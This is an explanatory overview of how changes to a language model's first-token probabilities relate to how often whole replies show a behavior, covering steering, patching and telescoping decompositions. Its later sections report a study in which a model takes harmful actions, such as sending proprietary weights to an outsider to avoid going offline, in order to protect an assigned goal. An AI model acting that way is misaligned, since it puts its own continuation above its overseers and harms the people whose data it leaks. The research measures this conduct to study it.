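# From effects on a single next token to how often a language model shows a behavior

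## What is a first-token effect, and what is a behavior rate?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software around the model draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. Chatbots work this way, and so do agents that write code or operate other programs.

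Much research on language models looks for ways to change how they behave, such as making them flatter users less or refuse dangerous requests more reliably. To check whether a change worked, researchers can compare the model's probabilities for the first piece of its reply with and without the change. They can also generate many complete replies each way and count how many show the behavior. The first measurement takes far less computation, and researchers often use it in place of the second. But either result can change a lot while the other hardly changes.

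### From a prompt to a reply

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. An introductory lecture from Stanford (2025) uses the example "So long and thanks for all". Given those words, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, even an unlikely one such as "aardvark", and the generation procedure then picks one.

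Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of about a dozen to a hundred layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number.

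The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the distribution sharper or flatter. At T = 1 it drops out of the formula. Only the gaps between logits matter here, because, as Wu and Xu note in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities where they were.

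Suppose a user pastes in a poem and asks for an opinion, and only three tokens could plausibly open the reply: "Thanks" with a logit of 2, "Great" with 1 and "The" with −1. At temperature 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035. If a change to the model adds 2 to the logit of "Great" only, the probability of "Great" rises to 0.72, and that of "Thanks" falls to 0.27 even though its logit hasn't changed.

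Sampling then draws one token at random from this distribution. (Greedy decoding, the main alternative, always takes the most probable one.) The drawn token joins the context and the model computes a fresh distribution for the next position, until it produces a token that marks the end or the reply hits a length limit. The probability of a complete reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product, which Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write out as their starting point:

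P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Any particular long reply is very unlikely. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the model would produce that exact sequence less than once in a billion samples on average. The probability of one exact text is therefore a poor measure of a behavior.

### Interventions and the first-token effect

An intervention is any change whose effect a researcher wants to know. Three kinds recur in this literature.

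The simplest method is to put examples in the prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 question-and-answer exchanges in the context, with answers that fit a certain persona, and measured how closely the next answer matched that persona. The model's weights don't change.

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) writes this as h ← h + αv, where h is the residual stream at some layer, v is a fixed direction and α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to take the difference between the model's average activations on texts that show a concept and on texts that don't.

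Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting part of the computation with the saved values. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the overwritten part carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for each component shows where the model handles that information.

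All of these can change the distribution over the next token. The first-token effect is the change that an intervention makes to the distribution over the first token of the reply. That distribution consists of tens of thousands of probabilities, so researchers usually summarize the change with one number. They usually use the change in either the probability of a single token or the logit difference, which is the logit of one token minus that of another. At temperature 1, the logit difference equals the log of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. In the poem example, the logit difference between "Great" and "Thanks" went from −1 to +1, so the ratio of their probabilities grew by a factor of e², about 7.4.

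When a question allows only two answers, their probabilities depend only on the logit difference d, the first answer's logit minus the second's. Considering only those two answers, the probability of the first is σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where σ is the logistic function. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) measures a model's preference between a harmful act and a refusal this way, using the logits of the two answer labels.

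### The behavior rate

Whether a reply is flattery depends on the whole reply. "Great effort, but the rhythm falls apart in the second verse" is not flattery, even though it opens with "Great". A reply can also flatter without using that word, as in "The imagery is beyond anything I have read". A judge sorts finished replies into those that show the behavior and those that do not. The judge may be a fixed rule, a person, or a second language model with written instructions. Mathematically, it is a function J that takes a whole reply and returns 1 or 0, and the behavior is the set of replies for which J returns 1.

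The behavior rate is the total probability of that set:

behavior rate = Σ P(y | x), over all replies y with J(y) = 1.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the same quantity "elicitation probability", the chance that an output sampled for a given query shows the behavior. Dorman and colleagues apply the idea to a small model trained on children's stories, where the behavior is a story that a standard readability formula rates as very hard to read, which no single token could determine. The rate also depends on temperature and the other decoding settings, which change P(y | x), so a rate is incomplete without them.

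Researchers can't sum over all possible replies, so they sample some and count how many show the behavior. For each steering strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues drew 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had a judge model (Gemma 3 12B) mark whether the target concept was present. Each point on a curve therefore uses 384 judged replies. For a single prompt with a true rate of one half, the standard error from 32 samples is still about 9 percentage points.

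Judge models introduce their own errors. Jaipersaud and Creager compared their judge model's labels with one author's reading of 30 long agent runs and found that the two agreed on 25. The judge used separate labels for harmful actions, refusals, and replies that were neither, but a measurement restricted to two answer tokens cannot represent that third category.

### Why researchers measure tokens anyway

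Token measures avoid most of these problems. Reading the first-token distribution takes one forward pass (one run of the model over the prompt), whereas sampling a reply takes a pass for each of its tokens. The probabilities have no sampling noise, and nobody has to build or check a judge. Jones and colleagues used similarly easy-to-compute probabilities for most of their experiments, but warned that the probability of one specific output may not match how likely the model is to produce the behavior in general.

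Logits are also differentiable, so we can compute how a tiny change in an activation changes the logit difference. Attribution patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda mention as a fast approximation for large models, uses this to estimate how much each component matters without running a separate experiment for each. A count of judged replies can't be differentiated in this way, because it depends on random sampling and yes-or-no verdicts.

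A third advantage of the logit difference comes from the model's architecture. Because the residual stream is a sum, a component can easily add a set amount, say +1, to a logit difference, but not to a probability. For that reason, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. It also cancels out anything that raises both tokens' logits equally. But Heimersheim and Nanda caution that crude damage to the model tends to flatten its distribution, which can raise the logit difference for the right answer by making the wrong one less likely.

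Token measures can also detect changes too small for sampling to catch. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the probabilities of concept-related tokens may rise while the sampled rate seems constant, because those tokens are still too rare to appear in the samples. This sensitivity is useful for studying the model's internals, but it means that a clear token effect may have no consequence that users would see.

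### Equal logit shifts, unequal probability changes

Even when a reply is a single token, you can't tell from a shift in logits alone how much the frequency of an answer changes. In a choice between two tokens, adding 2 to the logit difference multiplies the odds by 7.4, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability.

| Probability before | Probability after a shift of +2 | Rise in percentage points |
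|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 35 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 46 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

The row that starts at 0.27 shows the largest possible change in probability for its logit shift. Wu and Xu proved that if an intervention changes the logits by amounts that differ by at most s across the vocabulary, then no token's probability can move by more than tanh(s/(4T)). For s = 2 at temperature 1, this limit is 0.46, which a two-token choice reaches when it climbs from 0.27 to 0.73. The bound gives no minimum, and near 0 or 1 the actual change can be tiny. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives an example near 1, where a token's logit must rise by 9.22 to take its probability from 99% to 99.9999%, a gain of less than one percentage point.

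This curve accounts for some behavior that looks sudden. Bigelow and colleagues modeled the log-odds of a persona-matching answer as a sum of two terms, one for the steering strength and another that grows with the number of examples in the prompt. Both terms change smoothly, but the probability stays low at first, rises quickly as the log-odds pass zero, and then levels off. Fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, the formula predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. This fit is strong evidence that the effects of steering and in-context examples add up on the logit scale. But the persona experiments measured only the probability of a "Yes" or "No" token, so they don't show what happens in longer replies.

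The choice of scale can change what a researcher concludes. In a patching experiment on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two scales on the same runs. The relative weight of the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 in probabilities and 1.22 in logit differences. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives good reasons for using each scale. Logits expose components that push an answer down, which probabilities near zero hide. Probabilities show how a token compares with the rest of the vocabulary and allow comparison between models whose logits differ in overall size. Reporting both is a sensible precaution. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) did so for a gap in coding behavior and found that it grew in both log-odds and raw rates over the course of a model's reinforcement learning.

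### Averaging over prompts

Researchers rarely care about a single prompt, so they average over many. The chance that a randomly chosen prompt gets a certain answer is the average of the prompts' probabilities. Averaging the logit differences first and converting the mean to a probability gives a different number, as Jaipersaud and Creager note about their own measure, because the conversion follows a curve. For example, if two prompts have logit differences of −6 and +2, the mean is −2, which converts to a probability of 0.12. The two prompts' probabilities are 0.002 and 0.88, which average 0.44.

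An effect can also have opposite signs in logits and in probabilities. Suppose an intervention changes one prompt's logit difference from −8 to −4 and another's from 0 to −1. The average logit difference rises by 1.5. But the first prompt's probability rises only from 0.0003 to 0.018, while the second's falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so the answer appears about 11 percentage points less often across the two prompts. An average logit shift can still be a good summary of what an intervention does inside the model, but to find how often an answer appears, one has to convert each prompt's logits to probabilities before averaging.

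That arithmetic works for a one-token answer. In a reply of 200 tokens, sampling draws from 200 distributions, and a first-token measurement covers only one of them. The others depend on the tokens that came before, so changing a single token affects every later step, as Wu and Xu observe. An intervention that stays active can also change those later distributions directly. In the poem example, a rise from 0.26 to 0.72 means that, on average, 46 more replies in every 100 will open with "Great". How many more will flatter depends on what the model writes after "Great", "Thanks" and "The", and the intervention may have changed that too.

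## How do next-token probabilities combine into a behavior rate?

Every reply has exactly one first token, so the behavior rate is a weighted average over first tokens. Let p(v) be the probability that the reply opens with token v, and let Q(v) be the probability that a reply opening with v ends up showing the behavior. Then the behavior rate R is

R = Σ p(v) Q(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Q(v) is the continuation rate of v. It covers everything that happens after the first token, including the decoding settings and the judge's verdict.

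Jaipersaud and Creager derived this formula for a choice between two tokens. In one of their protocols, the model first answers with a label that stands for either a harmful act or a refusal, and then calls a tool. If q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities of a harmful call after the harmful label and after the refusal label, the overall probability of a harmful call is

q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) σ(d/T),

where d is the logit difference between the labels and T is the temperature at which the model samples the label. The logits determine how often each label appears, and q₀ and q₁ determine what follows. To estimate q₀ and q₁, Jaipersaud and Creager used forced continuation, which means inserting a chosen token and sampling the rest. The model conditions only on the tokens in its transcript, so an inserted label has the same continuation rate as a sampled one. That makes it possible to measure what follows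 a token the model almost never picks.

### One first-token effect, three outcomes

Suppose the behavior is refusal, and replies open with either "I" or "Here". An intervention raises the probability of "I" from 0.2 to 0.6, so that of "Here" falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Assume for now that the intervention changes nothing else. What happens to the refusal rate depends on the two continuation rates:

| Q("I") | Q("Here") | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Change |
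|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.56 | +0.34 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.39 | −0.34 |

The top row fits a model that refuses with "I can't help with that" and complies with "Here is a draft". In the middle row, the opening word is only a matter of style. The bottom row fits a model that complies with "I'd be glad to" and refuses with "Here's why I won't do that". Someone who measured only the first-token distribution would record the same effect in all three cases, a rise of 1.79 in the logit difference.

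In each row, the change in the rate is 0.4 times the gap between the two continuation rates. For any number of first tokens, with p′ for the probabilities under the intervention,

R′ − R = Σ [p′(v) − p(v)] Q(v).

Because the probability changes sum to zero, only the differences between continuation rates affect how much the behavior rate changes. If the intervention moves a total probability δ from some tokens to others, the behavior rate can change by at most δ times the gap between the highest and lowest continuation rates. Without knowing Q, a first-token measurement therefore gives an upper limit on the size of the change (0.4 in this example) but not its direction. This limit also assumes that the intervention doesn't change Q.

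### Interventions that act at every position

Steering often stays on while the model writes the whole reply, and then it changes the distribution over every token. To account for all of these changes, write s for the reply so far, p(v | s) and p′(v | s) for the next-token probabilities without and with the intervention, and Q(s, v) for the continuation rate after s and then v, computed in the unchanged model. The exact change in the behavior rate is

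R′ − R = Σₜ E[ Σᵥ (p′(v | s) − p(v | s)) Q(s, v) ].

Here t runs over the positions in the reply, and the expectation E averages over the first t − 1 tokens, s, of replies that the changed model produces. (Replies differ in length, but we can pad the short ones with end markers that don't affect the verdict.)

For the proof, imagine that the changed model writes the first t tokens of a reply and the unchanged model writes the rest. Call the resulting behavior rate Rₜ. With t = 0 the unchanged model writes everything, so R₀ = R. If the longest reply has n tokens, then Rₙ = R′. We can therefore split the total change into steps:

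R′ − R = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁).

This sum telescopes, meaning that all the intermediate rates cancel. Rₜ and Rₜ₋₁ differ only in which model writes token t. In both cases, the changed model writes the first t − 1 tokens and the unchanged model writes everything after position t. After a given beginning s, the behavior rate is Σ p′(v | s) Q(s, v) if the changed model writes token t and Σ p(v | s) Q(s, v) if the unchanged model does. Subtracting the second from the first and averaging over s gives the term for position t in the formula.

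The result comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved it for an agent that moves through states with no fixed end, and researchers now call it the performance difference lemma. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives a detailed proof that separates out one step at a time, and leaves the version with a fixed number of steps as an exercise. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives that version for language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The judge's verdict takes the place of the reward.

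At position 1 there is no earlier text to average over, so the first term is Σ [p′(v) − p(v)] Q(v), the same expression as before. This first-token contribution is how much the rate would change if the intervention applied only while the model chose the first token. A first-token measurement omits all the other terms.

Those terms can be large. Suppose that, in the top row of the table, "I" leads to only two continuations, "can't", which always means refusal, and "can", which never does. In the unchanged model, the probability of "can't" after "I" is 0.9. The intervention raises the probability of "I" to 0.6 as before, but also lowers the probability of "can't" after "I" to 0.5. It changes nothing after "Here". The new refusal rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, which is 0.10 higher than the original 0.22. The first token contributes +0.34 to this change, and the second position contributes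 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.24. If the probability of "can't" after "I" fell to 0.2 instead, the refusal rate would drop to 0.14, below the original rate, even though the first-token contribution would still be +0.34.

### Whose prefixes, whose continuations

The −0.24 uses the changed model's probability of reaching "I", which is 0.6. With the unchanged model's 0.2, the second position would contribute only −0.08, and the total would be 0.26 instead of 0.10. Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure mismatch". A large effect after a rare beginning looks unimportant in samples from the unchanged model, but the intervention may have made that beginning common. Li and colleagues correct for this by weighting each beginning by its probability under the changed model divided by its probability under the unchanged model, which is 3 for "I" in this example.

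There is also a mirror image of the formula. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, telescoped from the other end of the reply, which amounts to averaging over the unchanged model's beginnings and using the changed model's continuation rates. It is just as exact, but it divides the total differently:

| Beginnings from | Continuation rates from | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total |
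|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed model | Unchanged model | +0.34 | −0.24 | +0.10 |
| Unchanged model | Changed model | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| Unchanged model | Unchanged model | +0.34 | −0.08 | +0.26 |

So the share of an effect that we attribute to the first token depends partly on which model we choose to finish the reply. The first token contributes 0.34 if the original model finishes it and 0.18 if the changed model does. Both values are correct, but they measure slightly different things, so a paper that reports such a share should state which one it computed.

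The bottom row is an approximation, but it requires only replies from the original model. Mao and colleagues show that common reinforcement learning methods for language models rely on it. Its error comes from changes at one position combining with changes at later ones. In the example, the error is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Mao and colleagues proved that if the intervention moves at most δ of the probability at each position of a T-token reply, the error for a yes-or-no verdict is at most 2T(T − 1)δ². For a 200-token reply, this limit is about 8 percentage points when δ = 0.001, but far above 100 points, and therefore uninformative, when δ = 0.01. Real errors may be much smaller than this worst case, but small changes at each position don't by themselves justify using the approximation for a long reply.

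### Small interventions

For a sufficiently weak intervention, the products of changes at different positions become negligible and the formula simplifies. Let λ be the strength of the intervention, with λ = 0 for the unmodified model. In the sum of P(y)J(y) over all replies y that defines the behavior rate, the judge's verdict J(y) doesn't depend on λ, so only P(y) changes. The derivative of P(y) equals P(y) times the derivative of log P(y), and log P(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens. If S(y) is the sum of the derivatives of those log-probabilities, then

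dR/dλ = E[J(y) S(y)] = Cov(J, S),

where E and Cov are the mean and covariance over replies from the model at the current strength. The second equality holds because S averages to zero, since the probabilities of all replies must keep adding up to 1.

Statisticians call S the score, and this is the score-function identity. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train neural networks whose units produce random outputs. He proved that the reward minus a baseline, multiplied by the derivative of the log-probability of the output, is an unbiased estimate of how the expected reward changes, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled output. For tasks with a single reward at the end, his method sums the derivatives over all time steps, just as S sums over tokens.

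A small intervention raises the behavior rate if the replies it makes more likely tend to show the behavior. For example, an intervention that makes the model more formal could change the probabilities of thousands of tokens without changing the refusal rate, if formal and informal replies are equally likely to be refusals.

Because J is either 0 or 1, we can also write the covariance as

dR/dλ = R(1 − R) × (average S among replies with the behavior − average S among replies without it).

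Dividing by R(1 − R) gives the slope of the log-odds of the behavior, so the difference between the two averages has the same role for whole replies as a change in the logit difference has for two tokens. As with two tokens, a given difference changes the rate least when the rate is near 0 or 1.

Suppose the intervention only adds λ to the logit of "I" at the first position, at temperature 1. S is 1 − p("I") for replies that open with "I" and −p("I") for the others. In the top row of the first table, the refusal rate's initial slope in λ is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.136, so a logit shift of 0.1 raises the rate by about 1.4 percentage points. The slope changes as λ grows, so extending it in a straight line to the full shift of 1.79 predicts a rise of 24 percentage points, while the true rise is 34.

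When the intervention acts at every position, S splits into one part for each position, and so does the covariance. The part for position 1 is the covariance, over first tokens v, between Q(v) and the derivative of log p(v). In this limit, both exact formulas give the same first-token contribution, so its size is no longer ambiguous. Later positions still contribute, however weak the intervention. If steering changes every position by a similar small amount, the first position may well account for only a small part of the total.

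### What makes a token matter

An intervention's effect through a particular token depends on how often the reply reaches a point where that token could appear, how much the intervention changes the token's probability there, and how much its continuation rate differs from those of the alternatives. These three factors are multiplied, so if any of them is zero, the token contributes nothing. For example, an intervention may shift a lot of probability from "can't" to "cannot" without affecting whether the reply is a refusal. Similarly, a token that would completely change the outcome has no effect if the intervention doesn't change its probability.

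*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) describes generation as a tree in which each partial reply is a node with its own next-token distribution. If two models' distributions differ only in one part of the tree, their replies can differ only when they enter that part. So if 1% of replies reach it, the models' behavior rates can differ by at most one percentage point, however much the distributions there differ.

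A token's effect on a behavior can be measured as the chance of the behavior just after the model writes the token, minus the chance just before. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference the advantage. *TPPO* (2026), which concerns training models to solve problems, defines a token's true advantage as the change it causes in the probability of eventual success. In the top row of the first table, the chance of refusal is 0.22 before the first token. It rises by 0.68 if the token is "I" and falls by 0.17 if it is "Here". Weighted by the tokens' original probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, the two changes must cancel, because sampling from the unchanged model can't shift its average rate.

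A token that the model was almost certain to write can't have a large advantage. If a token has probability p, its advantage equals (1 − p) times the gap between its own continuation rate and the average for all the other tokens. At p = 0.99, the advantage can't exceed one percentage point. The tokens that matter most within a reply are therefore those where the model had a real chance of writing something else that would have led to a different outcome.

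Over a complete reply, the tokens' advantages add up to the verdict minus the original rate. If a model refuses 22% of the time and a particular reply is a refusal, they sum to 1 − 0.22 = 0.78. That total might come from one token or build up over many.

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) uses this quantity to find what it calls pivotal tokens in problem solutions. The method samples completions from points in a solution, checks whether they reach the right answer, and looks for single tokens at which the success rate changes sharply. It then builds training examples that contrast a token that raises the chance of success with one that lowers it, both following the same text. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for drops in the success rate during mathematical reasoning, counting only those too large to be sampling noise. Both papers study correct answers, but the same quantity can be defined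 for any behavior a judge can recognize. These methods find where a model's replies are sensitive to the choice of a single token. Predicting the effect of an intervention also requires knowing whether it changes the probabilities at those points.

### Changing the token versus editing the activations

So far, an intervention at the first position has meant a change in which token the model samples there. Many experiments instead edit the model's activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model computes the first-token distribution, and then let it write the rest without further edits. Such an edit usually changes more than the first token.

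*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) explains that an edit to an activation spreads upward through the remaining layers and forward into future tokens. It reaches future tokens through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between positions. In each layer, the model computes vectors called a key and a value for every token. For each later token, it compares that token's own vector with the keys to determine how much of each value to take in. Software stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them at every step. The later layers compute their keys and values from the edited activation, so the edit can affect every token of the reply.

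This means that the edited model conditions on more than its transcript. Two replies can both open with "Here" and still continue differently, because one of them follows an edited prompt. If Q′(v) is the continuation rate with the edit in place, the full change is

R′ − R = Σ [p′(v) − p(v)] Q(v) + Σ p′(v) [Q′(v) − Q(v)].

The first sum is the effect of sampling different first tokens, and the second is the effect of continuing differently after the same token. In the earlier example with "can't", they were +0.34 and −0.24. A researcher can separate them by sampling the first token with the edit, then running the prompt again without the edit and continuing from that token. The resulting rate includes the first sum but not the second.

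*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a reason to expect the second sum to matter. It proves that, under certain conditions, editing the vector of one existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention component's output as adding another token to the prompt. The proof covers one component in one layer and holds the other activations fixed, so it doesn't establish that a steered model as a whole behaves like a prompted one. But it shows how an edit could work like an added instruction that the model keeps attending to throughout its reply. In experiments with four models and five tasks, steering at the last prompt token alone often kept much of the effect of steering at every token. It could even influence the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. The experiments don't show whether the edit acted through the stored keys and values or through the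 different tokens it led the model to write early on.

Edits to the output of the last layer are an exception. No attention follows them, so they change the logits at that position and leave all stored keys and values unchanged. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical problem-solving, with one vector at one layer in each run. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, the last-layer vector mainly raised the probability that the solution would open with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. This is good evidence that most of the vector's benefit came through the first token. The vector also remained active at later positions, which could account for the rest.

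In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding token was "Step". Under greedy decoding, adding it to the prompt worked better than the steering vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector, which can't adjust to the position in the reply, also disturbed later steps. If so, the later terms in the telescoping sum were negative, and the first-token contribution alone would overstate the benefit.

### When the first-token effect is enough

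If we know Q for each token and the intervention doesn't change Q, we can calculate the change in the behavior rate from the first-token effect alone. We multiply each token's change in probability by its continuation rate, Q, and add up the results. This calculation is exact for an intervention of any size.

The change in a behavior's rate can sometimes be predicted without measuring every token in the vocabulary separately. Tokens whose probabilities don't change drop out of the sum. If the remaining tokens fall into two groups, with the same continuation rate within each group, the change depends only on how much probability moved between the groups and the gap between their rates. To predict only the direction of the change, it is enough to know which group has the higher rate.

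Q stays the same if the intervention only changes the logits at the first position, or replaces the first token and then stops. Q generally changes with fine-tuning, with steering that continues through the reply, and with examples in the prompt, which remain in the context for every later token. An edit to an earlier layer at the last prompt position can also change Q, because it can alter the stored keys and values that later tokens attend to. Small changes in Q cause only small errors in the prediction for R′ − R. If the intervention changes each continuation rate by at most 0.02, the prediction is off by at most two percentage points.

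Both conditions apply to each prompt separately. Suppose that on one prompt an intervention raises the probability of "I" by 0.8, but "I" and "Here" have the same continuation rate. On a second prompt the continuation rates differ by 0.8, but the intervention doesn't change the first-token probabilities. The refusal rate changes on neither prompt, but multiplying the average change in probability (0.4) by the average gap in continuation rates (0.4) would predict a rise of 16 percentage points. The correct prediction comes from multiplying the two within each prompt before averaging.

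## When does the first token settle the outcome?

The first token settles the outcome on a given prompt if every likely first token has a continuation rate close to 0 or 1. The behavior rate then nearly equals the combined probability of the first tokens that lead to the behavior. Researchers have tested how closely this holds for real replies, which range from a single letter followed by a tool call to thousands of tokens of reasoning.

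### A letter, then an action

The closest match comes from the experiment by Jaipersaud and Creager in which a model picks a label for harm or refusal and then calls a tool. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms into 252 conflicts. In each, the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could preserve an assigned goal only by doing harm. In one conflict, the model could avoid going offline for ten minutes only by sending proprietary model weights to an unauthorized outsider.

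The labels were the letters A and B. One of the two tools carried out the harmful act and the other declined it, and the model could reconsider before acting. The researchers wrote ten versions of each prompt, varying the wording and using both orders of the options. For each version, they sampled three actions after a letter drawn from the model's own distribution, one after inserting A, and one after inserting B, for a total of 12,600 actions across all prompts.

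After an inserted harmful letter, the model called the harmful tool in 2,483 of 2,520 cases. After an inserted refusal letter, it did so in 71 of 2,520. Adjusting for wording and order gives continuation rates of 0.981 and 0.034. If w is the probability of the harmful letter at the sampling temperature (0.7 here), the weighted average over first tokens becomes

harmful-action rate ≈ 0.034 + 0.947w.

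The same two constants work for nearly all the conflicts. Jaipersaud and Creager used log loss to score predictions on conflicts they had left out of the fit. Log loss is higher when the predicted probability of the actual outcome is lower. Replacing a single overall rate with the two constants lowered the loss by 0.592 per response, and letting the continuation rates vary by conflict lowered it by only another 0.013.

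The model had a strong preference in most conflicts, with a harmful-action rate near 0 in 62 of them and near 1 in 135. From ordinary samples alone, it would be hard to tell whether the letter influenced the action or both reflected the same preference. The insertions show that the letter influenced the action. Every prompt received both letters, so one of them went against the model's preference, and the action still followed the letter almost every time.

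The first token explains a share Var(Q) / (R(1 − R)) of the variance in the outcome, where Var(Q) is the variance of the continuation rate over first tokens. The share is 1 if the first token determines the outcome and 0 if it makes no difference. With two equally likely letters, it is 0.90 in this experiment. It is 0.67 in the earlier refusal example, where "I" and "Here" had continuation rates of 0.90 and 0.05.

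The share is so high partly because of the design. The model has to call one of two tools, and each tool matches one of the two letters, so the model has little left to decide once it has chosen a letter.

### The same conflicts in a story and in a mailbox

Jaipersaud and Creager then put 94 of the conflicts into short workplace stories. They asked the model to respond with a letter, a sentence describing its next action, or a single call to one of five tools. Based on the letter probabilities, the model would choose the harmful act 37.5% of the time. It chose the harmful act in 47.8% of its sentences and 73.8% of its tool calls.

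In the conflict about model weights, the harmful letter had a probability below 0.001 in all ten versions of the prompt, but the model sent the weights out in all ten sampled sentences and all ten tool calls.

These results are consistent with the formula, which applies to each prompt separately. A prompt that asks for a sentence has its own first tokens, such as "Send", and its sum doesn't include the probability of a letter on a different prompt. Wording may also matter, because the letter question explicitly described the act as a transfer to an unauthorized party, whereas a free reply could call it sending a file to a review panel. The experiment didn't test the effect of wording separately.

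The story also affected the letters, lowering the logit difference in favor of harm by roughly 7.5 compared with the bare version of each conflict. The conflicts stayed in mostly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The bare version therefore roughly predicted which conflicts would most favor harm in the story, but it was a poor predictor of the size of the logit differences.

To find where such differences come from, Jaipersaud and Creager split the harmful-action rate into two factors. A reply resolves the conflict if it either takes the harmful action or refuses to. A reply that does neither, for example by passing the problem to someone else, leaves the conflict unresolved. Then

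harmful-action rate = P(resolved) × P(harmful, given resolved).

They applied the same split to runs in which the model worked as an agent with a simulated mailbox of eight messages. In the easiest setting, the messages were already open and a note named the harmful action as the only way to preserve the goal. A harder setting left out the note, so the model had to infer which action would work. In the hardest setting, the messages were also unopened, so the model had to find the facts with mail tools. A judge model classified the 1,880 runs in each setting by how they ended.

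| Setting | Resolved | Harmful, given resolved | Harmful-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, answer by letter | 1 (by design) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Story, answer in a sentence | 0.917 | 0.521 | 0.478 |
| Story, answer by tool call | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.738 |
| Mailbox, messages open, harmful action named | 0.768 | 0.590 | 0.453 |
| Mailbox, messages open | 0.585 | 0.434 | 0.254 |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.028 |

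Tool calls resolved the conflict slightly less often than sentences did, but a far larger share of the resolved ones were harmful. In the mailbox, both the resolution rate and the harmful share of resolved runs fell as the model had more to work out. When the messages were unopened, the model took the harmful action in 2.8% of runs and refused in about 13%, while 84% ended without a resolution. The low harmful-action rate therefore doesn't show reliable refusal. The model refused more often, in 33% of runs, when the messages were open and no note named the action.

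The fall in the share of resolved runs is better supported than the fall in the harmful share, for which the intervals included zero when Jaipersaud and Creager allowed for their particular selection of goals and harms. Their judge was also less reliable in the setting with open messages and no note, where it agreed with a human reading on 6 of 10 runs. All of these figures come from one model.

The first token is of little use for predicting how a mailbox run will end. If the messages are unopened, the sensible first step is to list or search the mail, whether the run ends in harm, refusal or neither. The facts that create the conflict enter the context later, from outside the model.

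### A correct first token, a wrong answer

Even a short factual answer can go wrong after its first token. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied this in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, using eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions from PopQA, such as who wrote a certain book. Each prompt began with three worked examples, so that the answer itself would normally start at the first token.

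A question counted as a failure if the correct answer's first token didn't have the highest logit among tokens containing a letter or digit. Each model had between 358 and 426 failures. Ruscio and Thompson then edited the model so that it would start its answer correctly. A token's logit is the dot product of the model's final vector, h, with an output vector for that token. They changed h only along the direction of the correct token's output vector:

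h ← h + (T − u·h)u.

Here u is that direction, scaled to length 1, and T is the median value of u·h on questions the model got right. The edit requires knowing the answer, so it can test what the first token does but can't be used to correct a model in practice.

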